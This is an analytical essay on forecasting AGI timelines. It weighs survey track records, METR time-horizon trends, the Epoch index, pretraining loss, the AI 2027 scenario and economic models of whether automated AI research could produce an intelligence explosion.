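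Most forecasts of when AGI will arrive can't be checked for decades, but many of the same groups have also made short-term predictions. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, collected forecasts for the end of that year from 421 people. Epoch AI found that their median predictions for benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) were mostly close. They were furthest off on revenue, which grew almost fivefold in a year.

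LEAP's experts did worse on benchmarks. In Wave 4, at the end of 2025, they predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early. The set had only 15 problems, so each correct answer is worth almost seven points.

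In Wave 8, panelists predicted what AI's time horizon would be at the end of 2026. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the best system completes with 80% success. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluator METR measured a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

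| Forecast | Who made it | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems, end of 2025 | AI Digest participants | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems, end of 2025 | AI Digest participants | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks, end of 2025 | AI Digest participants | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest participants | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
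| Hard programming problems, 2026 | LEAP experts | 14% | 33% soon after the survey |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | LEAP experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The last row comes from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a LEAP panelist, concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. He found that leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since developments they predicted in six months usually took six to 18 months. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so these findings fit his earlier position, but he also reported his own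 errors. For example, he had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

The largest errors were in mathematics. LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that, by 2040, AI would help to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved it, although formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds up, it is consistent with the experts' 60% forecast, but the timing counts against them. Spread over about fifteen years, 60% is only around 5% a year, and the solution came in roughly the first year. Todd had been more sceptical than the experts, giving a 7% chance by December 2027.

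The AI Impacts participants missed by far more. In December 2024, their median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was about 2054, which was 28 years after OpenAI published its solution and 12 years after their own date for machines that could do every task better than people. They probably considered each question separately and never compared the answers, although the order could be defended because a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for generations might take even a better mathematician years.

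### Who answered

In 2023 AI Impacts invited every author whose address it could find, about 20,000 people, and 15% took part. About 10% replied to the December 2024 survey, and the analysis covered 1,580 of them. Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that such a response rate is normal for a survey this large. She and her colleagues offered participants $50 and kept the invitation vague so that the replies would not come mainly from people with strong opinions about AI risk. Only about 10% of participants said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

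The known biases probably make the dates slightly too late. People who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI sooner than those who took it in North America, and they were less likely to respond. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the 2024 wave, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its participants. These researchers see new systems before anyone else, but they have a financial interest in believing that AI will soon be very capable.

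AI Digest's participants came mostly through its newsletter and its posts on X, and most were early in their careers. Half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040. AI Impacts ran its fourth survey at about the same time, with nearly the same definition, and got an estimate of 2042. Averaging methods may account for some of the difference, but most of it probably comes from who took part. People who expect HLMI soon are more likely to follow a newsletter about AI and to spend time forecasting it.

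A biased group of forecasters can still be accurate. A year in advance, AI Digest's self-selected enthusiasts predicted the 2025 FrontierMath score almost exactly, while LEAP's more carefully chosen experts later underestimated progress on programming. Grace and colleagues note that their participants are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

Superforecasters have a record of accuracy, but mostly on short-term questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters judged events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days ahead. That is little evidence of how well they forecast questions that will take twenty years to settle. AI forecasters have the same limitation. An AI won Metaculus's seasonal tournament for the first time in September 2026, but the questions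 were all settled within months.

### Whether past underestimates justify earlier dates

If forecasters have repeatedly underestimated the pace of AI progress, it seems reasonable to move their AGI dates earlier. LEAP's forecasts also support doing so. Its experts expected the time horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December 2026, doubling about every seven months, but did not expect it to reach eight hours until 2030. For both median forecasts to be right, the doubling time would have to rise to about two and a half years or more as soon as 2026 ended. Superforecasters expected eight hours in 2028, which implies a much milder slowdown. The experts may have had reasons to expect progress to stall, but it seems more likely that they followed the trend for the current year and then became more cautious about later years.

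The misses provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Todd traces many of his errors to one question, whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He and many others forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one, but AI stayed on the new one, so their forecasts were bound to be too low on almost every benchmark. Many have since corrected this, as Todd did by the end of 2025, so a reader who adjusts the newer forecasts by the size of the old errors may correct the same mistake twice.

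Accurate benchmark forecasts are also weaker evidence for early AGI dates than they seem. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that AI Digest's participants had a median HLMI date of 2030 and were about right on benchmarks, which would "naively" put HLMI on track for 2030. But participants who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted the benchmarks just as well. The two groups disagreed partly about how much a high benchmark score implies about ordinary work, which the scores themselves cannot settle. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. But customers paid far more for AI than even the enthusiasts had predicted.

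The underestimates are therefore best treated as evidence about the kinds of work in which they occurred. They give good reason to expect AI to master mathematics, programming and other tasks with checkable answers sooner than the surveys suggest. LEAP's definition of AGI covers much more desk work than that. But its panelists gave their dates four months before the Navier–Stokes result, and 2050 now seems more likely to be too late than too early. HLMI also requires machines that can wire a house and perform surgery. The forecasts scored so far include little physical work, so they give little reason to expect machines to master it sooner than the surveys suggest.

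## Extrapolating AI capabilities: time horizons and AI 2027

A forecaster can measure what AI systems do now and extend the trend, instead of asking people for a date. Forecasters most often use METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. METR usually quotes it at a 50% success rate, while LEAP's panelists predicted it at 80%. *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027, used the time horizon as a main input.

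### How METR measures a time horizon

METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with an automatic check for success. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks, METR has no reliable times and uses experts' estimates instead.

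An AI system then attempts every task six times. Longer tasks usually have lower success rates, and METR fits a logistic curve to them:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula gives a 50% success rate when t equals H, so H is the 50% time horizon. METR also uses the curve to find the task length at which the success rate is 80%.

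An AI system with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take people two hours, though AI agents usually finish several times faster than people. The chance of success varies among tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so running it again would help with only some of its failures.

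### Extending the trend

In 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2 failed at every task that took people more than a minute, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025). By March 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 59 minutes. Over that period, the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR (2026) found a similar doubling time of 196 days after enlarging its task set.

Growth has since been much faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The rise from 59 minutes to 27 hours is 4.8 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months, which is slightly slower than METR's estimate. However, the 59-minute and 27-hour figures come from different task sets.

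A work-year of 2,000 hours is 74 times as long as 27 hours, or about 6.2 doublings (log₂ 74). The table starts from November 2026 and compares the recent pace with the older one.

| Time horizon | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 2.6 | September 2027 | mid-2028 |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | late 2028 | mid-2030 |
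| Ten work-years (20,000 hours) | 9.5 | late 2029 | mid-2032 |

In 2025 METR projected that AI systems would become able to complete tasks that take people a month sometime between late 2028 and early 2031. At the recent pace of progress, they would reach that point more than a year before late 2028.

The forecast dates depend more on the doubling time than on the starting point. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or only about four months at the recent pace. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The estimate is therefore a sound measure of past progress, but it can't show how long the pace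 will last.

The same proportional increase in METR's time horizon can be harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are all about equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may have made part of the earlier growth look more impressive than it was. But the best models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025, so this effect cannot explain the speed of the growth since then.

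If the horizon reaches 2,000 hours in late 2028, the best public model should complete about half of a set of clearly specified software tasks that would each take a skilled newcomer a year of work. People who already know a project work faster, perhaps up to ten times as fast. At that upper limit, the horizon would have to be ten times longer to cover a year of their work. That would take another 3.3 doublings, or a year at the recent pace and almost two at the older one.

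It is also unclear what would count as a year-long task. METR counts only work that people can't easily split into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task. Most projects that take a person-year involve several people, and timing one person on a year-long task would take a year. A 2,000-hour horizon also doesn't meet any of the definitions of the singularity, so a forecaster who uses it to predict one needs a theory of how such systems would affect AI research.

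### The Epoch Capabilities Index and pretraining loss

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses the scores to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

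*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay on the writer Ramez Naam's website, gives a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At fourteen points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, close to METR's figure. This makes it unlikely that METR's trend is peculiar to its own tasks. But most of the benchmarks in the index also have answers that a computer can check, so the agreement is weak evidence about other kinds of work.

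Progress has not sped up on every test. Epoch AI found faster progress on three of four measures around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The exception was WeirdML, where a model has only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. One explanation Epoch AI suggests is that companies have not focused their recent training on such conditions. If so, the acceleration partly reflects what companies choose to train for.

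Pretraining loss doesn't depend on a set of tasks at all. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, or piece of text. Its loss on a new text is

L = average of −ln(p)

where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, all measured on OpenAI's own code. With natural logarithms, this means that GPT-3.5 was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the mathematical model among 2.1.

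In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.70. From 0.76, the loss would reach that level in less than five months at the new rate and in almost three years at the old one.

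OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) proposes a similar but more mundane explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If that is right, the average since GPT-3.5, roughly 0.06 a year, is a better guide than either line, and the next step would take about a year.

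In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Yet time horizons grew enormously over the same period. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Nobody has found a reliable way to work out from a model's loss what it can do. The recent fall in loss is therefore evidence that OpenAI's base models are improving faster, but it can't be used to predict when human-level AI will arrive.

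### How AI 2027 reached superintelligence

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and two others at the AI Futures Project. When they published it, they considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later.

Their first milestone was a superhuman coder, an AI that does any programming work at a leading AI company faster and more cheaply than its best engineers. One of their two methods for dating it extended METR's 80% time horizon, then about 15 minutes, to the length at which they thought such a coder would exist. They gave a probability of 40–45% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months, then N doublings take

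D(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10D(1 − 0.9^N)

If each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before, the total time for all the doublings never exceeds ten times the length of the first. The horizon therefore goes to infinity at a finite date, as population does in von Foerster's model. If the first doubling takes five months, going from 15 minutes to ten work-years takes 41 months, compared with 81 months if every doubling takes five.

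In June 2025 titotal published a long critique, pointing out that on the accelerating curve, the predicted date hardly depends on how capable AI is today. In the example above, starting with a horizon of one second instead of 15 minutes delays the result by only six months. He also found that a curve the AI 2027 team had circulated did not match their model, and he drew several others that fit METR's data but diverged widely in later years.

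Lifland accepted some of these criticisms and corrected errors in the model, but defended the accelerating curve. He argued that an AI that can do everything people can do should succeed at tasks of any length, so its horizon must become infinite at some point. He also argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one day to two. These are reasonable arguments for some acceleration, but they don't show when it starts or how strong it is. The data did not show acceleration either. METR compared several curves for models released up to March 2025 and found that an ordinary exponential fit much better than a hyperbola.

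Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead have themselves since become more critical of the method. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says it has "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what time horizon would be enough to automate coding, or whether any finite one would.

AI 2027 forecasts the time from a superhuman coder to superintelligence by estimating how many years each step would take at the ordinary human pace of research, then dividing by the expected speedup from AI.

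| Milestone | Research speed-up | Years from previous milestone at human pace | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | – | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | 4 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | 19 | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 times | 95 | December 2027 |

For example, 19 years of research takes about three months if the speed-up rises from 25-fold to 250-fold during that work. Only the date in the first row is based partly on a measured trend. The other dates follow from the authors' judgements about the size of each gap and speed-up.

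### How the scenario compares with events

Most of these milestones are not due yet, but some smaller predictions are. AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score at the end of that year was 80.9%. AI 2027's self-assessment for 2025 put measurable progress at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace. According to the essay on Naam's website, the 2025 forecast predicted that AI would by now be doing software tasks that take people months, while METR's best figure for public models is 27 hours, measured at the easier 50% standard.

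On another measure, the scenario may have been too slow. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI speeds up the company's work. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), a Chinese news report, they found that Anthropic's internal capability index had risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, up from about 15. That is 1.9 times as fast, and METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current gain in speed. Since 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7, AI's contribution would make progress 1.7 times as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that this speed-up is five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

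The estimate depends heavily on how hard METR assumes the tests were. When METR changed its assumptions, the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and the low end would mean almost no acceleration. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check it. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

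### The authors' current dates

The authors now use a simulation called the AI Futures Model. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because new data suggested that time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo also used his judgement to cut the 80% time horizon he thought such a coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

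In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. A company with such an AI would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. After the METR report, he and his co-authors all said that such an AI would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down, though their methods produce a range of dates. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

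| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growing effect of each point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of how much AI helps | mid-2028 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because several rely on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic. The earliest date depends most directly on METR's estimate. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, a speed-up this large by November had less than a 4% chance before the report, so keeping only the runs that contain it selects futures in which AI research speeds up quickly. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May moved the predicted date later.

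Lifland's own median moved from about 2030 to 2027, mainly because of one report, and better data could move it back. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In February, before the Anthropic study, METR's Thomas Kwa predicted that AI would do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032. Kwa's model, listed in METR's *Notes*, is based on the AI Futures Model but is simpler, with only eight parameters.

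### From benchmarks to real research

All these forecasts need measurements that stay meaningful as AI improves, but METR's test suite had begun to run out of hard tasks by early 2026. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, almost four doublings. When a model solves nearly every task, its estimated horizon depends on a few long tasks and on the choice of curve. When METR (2026) fixed a mistake in its fitting method, recent horizons fell by up to 20%, while earlier ones changed less. By May, METR was warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. The November task set raises that ceiling, but at the recent pace, models would outgrow a fourfold increase in task length in only seven months.

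The tasks are also tidier than most work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that they don't involve working with others, that mistakes in them rarely have consequences, and that they must be automatically scorable. METR acknowledges these limits and has measured some of their effects. In one of its studies, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

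OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents succeed at real research tasks. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. A logistic curve through these figures gives a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon doubled every five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but still fast. The October horizon is about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours, but newcomers take longer on a task than people who know the project, and this difference could explain most of the gap.

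The same curves put the 80% horizon at 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, so it hardly grew. This calculation is rough because it extrapolates to much shorter tasks from only two figures for each month. But the essay on Naam's website also gets 16 minutes for OpenAI, and nine for Google. It concludes that forecasts derived from METR's chart are 33 to 41 times too high. At the recent pace, a constant gap of that size would delay a forecast by about a year and a half. The essay finds that the gap is growing, which would keep adding to the delay.

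Reliability matters more when nobody checks the result. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 15 hours and an 80% horizon of three hours. Under METR's formula, its 99% horizon would be about four minutes. This figure is only an illustration, since METR does not publish 99% horizons. Estimating them would require many more tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the estimate. A company can tolerate a high failure rate if a test easily catches the failures, as it often can in programming, but the failures are much harder to manage if they are discovered only after months of further research.

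AI is also much better at some parts of research than at others. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks in writing the code that runs finished models. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels, which suggests that AI may reach the same abilities later in fields where it now lags. The evidence is weaker for work that depends on judgement. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

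Designing a good evaluation takes research taste, the skill of knowing which questions and experiments are worth the effort. The AI Futures Project reached its forecast of July or September 2027 by extrapolating the models' research taste linearly. Research taste is much harder to measure than coding ability, and in METR's one direct test of it, the models were far behind METR's staff.

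## Whether automated AI research would run away

In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives nine months after a superhuman coder because the scenario assumes that AI research speeds up as AI takes it over. Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion once an ultraintelligent machine existed. Philosophers have since broken his argument into premises, and economists have expressed the most doubtful one as an equation.

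### Good's argument, premise by premise

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gave the argument its most careful form in *The Singularity*. Besides human-level AI, he defined AI+, which is more intelligent than any person, and AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
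2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise applies only if no disaster, decision to stop or other obstacle gets in the way. By "before long" Chalmers meant within centuries, and by "soon" within decades. If AI took forty years to reach superintelligence, he would therefore be right, but the forecast in *AI 2027* would be badly wrong.

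Chalmers defended the first premise by arguing that evolution produced intelligence without foresight, and that people could eventually emulate a brain. The progress of AI since 2010 is better evidence than either argument. For the second premise, he argued that people will probably build AI by a method they can extend. Having children also produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't extend that method to produce something much cleverer. Companies can extend neural network training by adding computing power and improving the algorithms. In mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, this has already produced results that people had failed to find for generations.

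The third premise turns progress into an explosion. It depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thought a 10% gain might well lead to a next gain of more than 10%. He suggested that Alan Turing was only modestly more intelligent than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important.

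One comparison between two people can't show that the gains would continue for many rounds. Suppose the first round improves AI by 10%, the second by 5%, the third by 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but the total improvement never exceeds about 21%.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that intelligence would keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was far beyond ours. The first is that such prolonged acceleration would be extraordinary, so predicting it requires very strong evidence. That is fair to ask of anyone who predicts runaway growth, but the prediction that AI research will go ten times faster for a year or two is a much weaker claim and needs less evidence.

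He also argues that good ideas get harder to find. In chipmaking, for example, keeping up Moore's law has taken more and more researchers. Automation could supply those researchers, so his objection holds only if the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than the research workforce.

Thorstad's third reason is that one slow step can hold up a whole process. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. If training a system requires two processes that cost the same, and AI can make only one cheaper, total efficiency can at most double. They expect such bottlenecks to produce "growth spurts" that stall until AI can also improve the remaining process.

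Growth must also stop at physical limits, but nobody knows how far above human ability they are. Ord lists several lower ceilings that AI might reach first, including the limits of silicon chips, of neural networks and of the information in the training data. An intelligence explosion could therefore end well short of a perfect reasoner. Chess programs already play far better than any person, so human ability is not a natural ceiling in every field.

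Finally, Thorstad points out that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, as in chess. Ord replies that this depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithms of playing strength, so a steady rise in rating is also an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Taking logarithms can't remove a mathematical singularity, because the logarithm of a quantity goes to infinity whenever the quantity does, but it can make growth before the singularity look much less dramatic. If the logarithmic scale is closer to what people mean by intelligence, Thorstad's objection is still fairly strong.

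### The returns ratio

The second objection, about ideas getting harder to find, is the easiest to express in numbers. Economists describe research with the equation

dA/dt = c·A^(1−β)·E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, for example how much a given amount of computing power can achieve. The left side is the speed at which A improves, and E is research effort, measured as the number of effective researchers. The constant c sets the pace, λ measures how much faster research goes when more researchers work at once, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

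growth rate of A = c·E^λ / A^β

With a fixed number of researchers and β above zero, growth slows as A rises. But suppose AI does all the research and, as in Ord's model, AI labour rises in proportion to software efficiency. Then E = kA, where k is a constant, and

growth rate of A = c·k^λ·A^(λ−β)

The growth rate now rises with A if the returns ratio r = λ/β is above 1. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises.

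*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has 22 authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. It works through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which gives r = 1.39. When A doubles, ideas become harder to find, which cuts the growth rate by about half, but the doubled workforce multiplies it by 2.64. Growth is then 2^0.39, or 1.31, times as fast, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

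If A at first doubles every 4.5 months, there are two ways to calculate when it goes to infinity. Li and colleagues treat the 4.5 months as the starting growth rate, 0.154 a month, which gives

1 / (0.39 × 0.154) ≈ 16.65 months

If the first doubling itself takes 4.5 months, the curve reaches infinity after 19 months. Chan and colleagues also give a figure of about 17 months, but for the time until progress is ten times as fast as today, when a year of today's progress would take about five weeks. The two figures are close because a hyperbola's growth rate reaches ten times its starting value only when 90% of the time to infinity has passed.

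Chan and colleagues treat the date when their model reaches infinity as the point where the model breaks down, not as a prediction. Economists have tested such equations on growth of a few percent a year, and the model applies them to growth many times faster. The equation also implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress instantly, but some problems have to be solved in order and chip speed is limited. At some point r must fall below 1.

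Ord uses r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which is the power of A in the combined equation. It is also 1.39 here, but only because β is so close to 1. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, the returns ratio would be 1.4 and Ord's r would be 1.2. Both have their threshold at 1, so either one shows whether growth accelerates.

A value of 1.40 for λ is odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, since people working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. The problem may be less serious than it looks, because the data restrict the ratio of λ to β more tightly than either number alone, but the timing depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ is 1 and r stays at 1.39, β is 0.72, and the time to reach infinity rises from 17 months to 23.

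### Where the estimates come from

The values of λ and β are averages of estimates by Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They studied three areas of AI, using the number of published papers to represent research effort and estimates of software efficiency to represent output. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1, but the other two, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values well below 1.

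These ranges do not cover every source of error. Looking only at papers on language models leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress, so they assumed the rate was constant. Chan and colleagues add that computing power grew quickly throughout the period, and some of the gains credited to better software may have depended on that growth. If so, estimates of r are too high for a world in which AI must improve its software on the same chips. But most estimates also leave out improvements made after the initial training, and including them would raise r.

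Ho and Whitfill also tried replacing papers with OpenAI's staff and computing power since late 2022. When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They used 1.1 a year for efficiency, 1.3 for computing power and 0.85 for staff, and gave computing power two-thirds of the weight:

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This is just below the threshold, while the estimates based on papers are above it. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. The later estimates support little more than that possibility.

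Another difficulty is what r measures. Most of these models describe AI becoming cheaper and more numerous, which Ord calls a "labour explosion", whereas Good had in mind machines becoming more intelligent. Ho and Whitfill say that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would probably have little effect on the world. If a brilliant researcher can solve problems that no number of mediocre ones could, gains in intelligence may matter more than these models allow. But intelligence may also improve much more slowly than efficiency.

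Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each 2.7-fold gain in software efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that efficiency has grown in proportion to research effort. Acceleration would then sustain itself if each extra point raised research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, AI would have to increase research effort about sevenfold every year to reach that threshold.

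They then compare this with what Anthropic's engineers reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. More recently, engineers reported working four times as fast with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound increase of 9% a point, which is below the threshold. The researchers think the engineers overestimated the gain, but they also think each point now adds more than it used to, so the current figure could be higher than the average since early 2025.

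The 15% threshold is also uncertain. It assumes that software efficiency triples every year, but one of the estimates listed in the paper is a tenfold rise. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, which 9% would exceed. If research effort has been growing faster than the calculation assumes, the threshold goes back up. The calculation shows what to measure, but it can't yet establish whether AI research is above the threshold. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) says that none of the reasons to expect the acceleration to fizzle out is overwhelming, and that its researchers "cannot rule out" a long and rapid one.

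### Whether computing power for experiments is the bottleneck

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could already run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's systems. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and an AI agent produces about 500,000 on research that would take a person a working day. But these AI researchers would have to share the same chips to test their ideas.

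Ho and Whitfill calculate a simple penalty for this. They assume that adding researchers always helps, but that researchers account for only a third of research effort and computing power accounts for the rest. If computing power stays fixed, λ falls to a third of its value, and so does r, which puts all their central estimates of r below 1. In the table, A doubles every 4.5 months at the start.

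| Assumption | λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Infinite date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues' example | 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months |
| Same r, with λ at its usual maximum | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 82% | 23 months |
| Weaker returns to more researchers | 1.20 | 1.01 | 1.19 | 88% | 34 months |
| Exactly at the threshold | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 100% | none |
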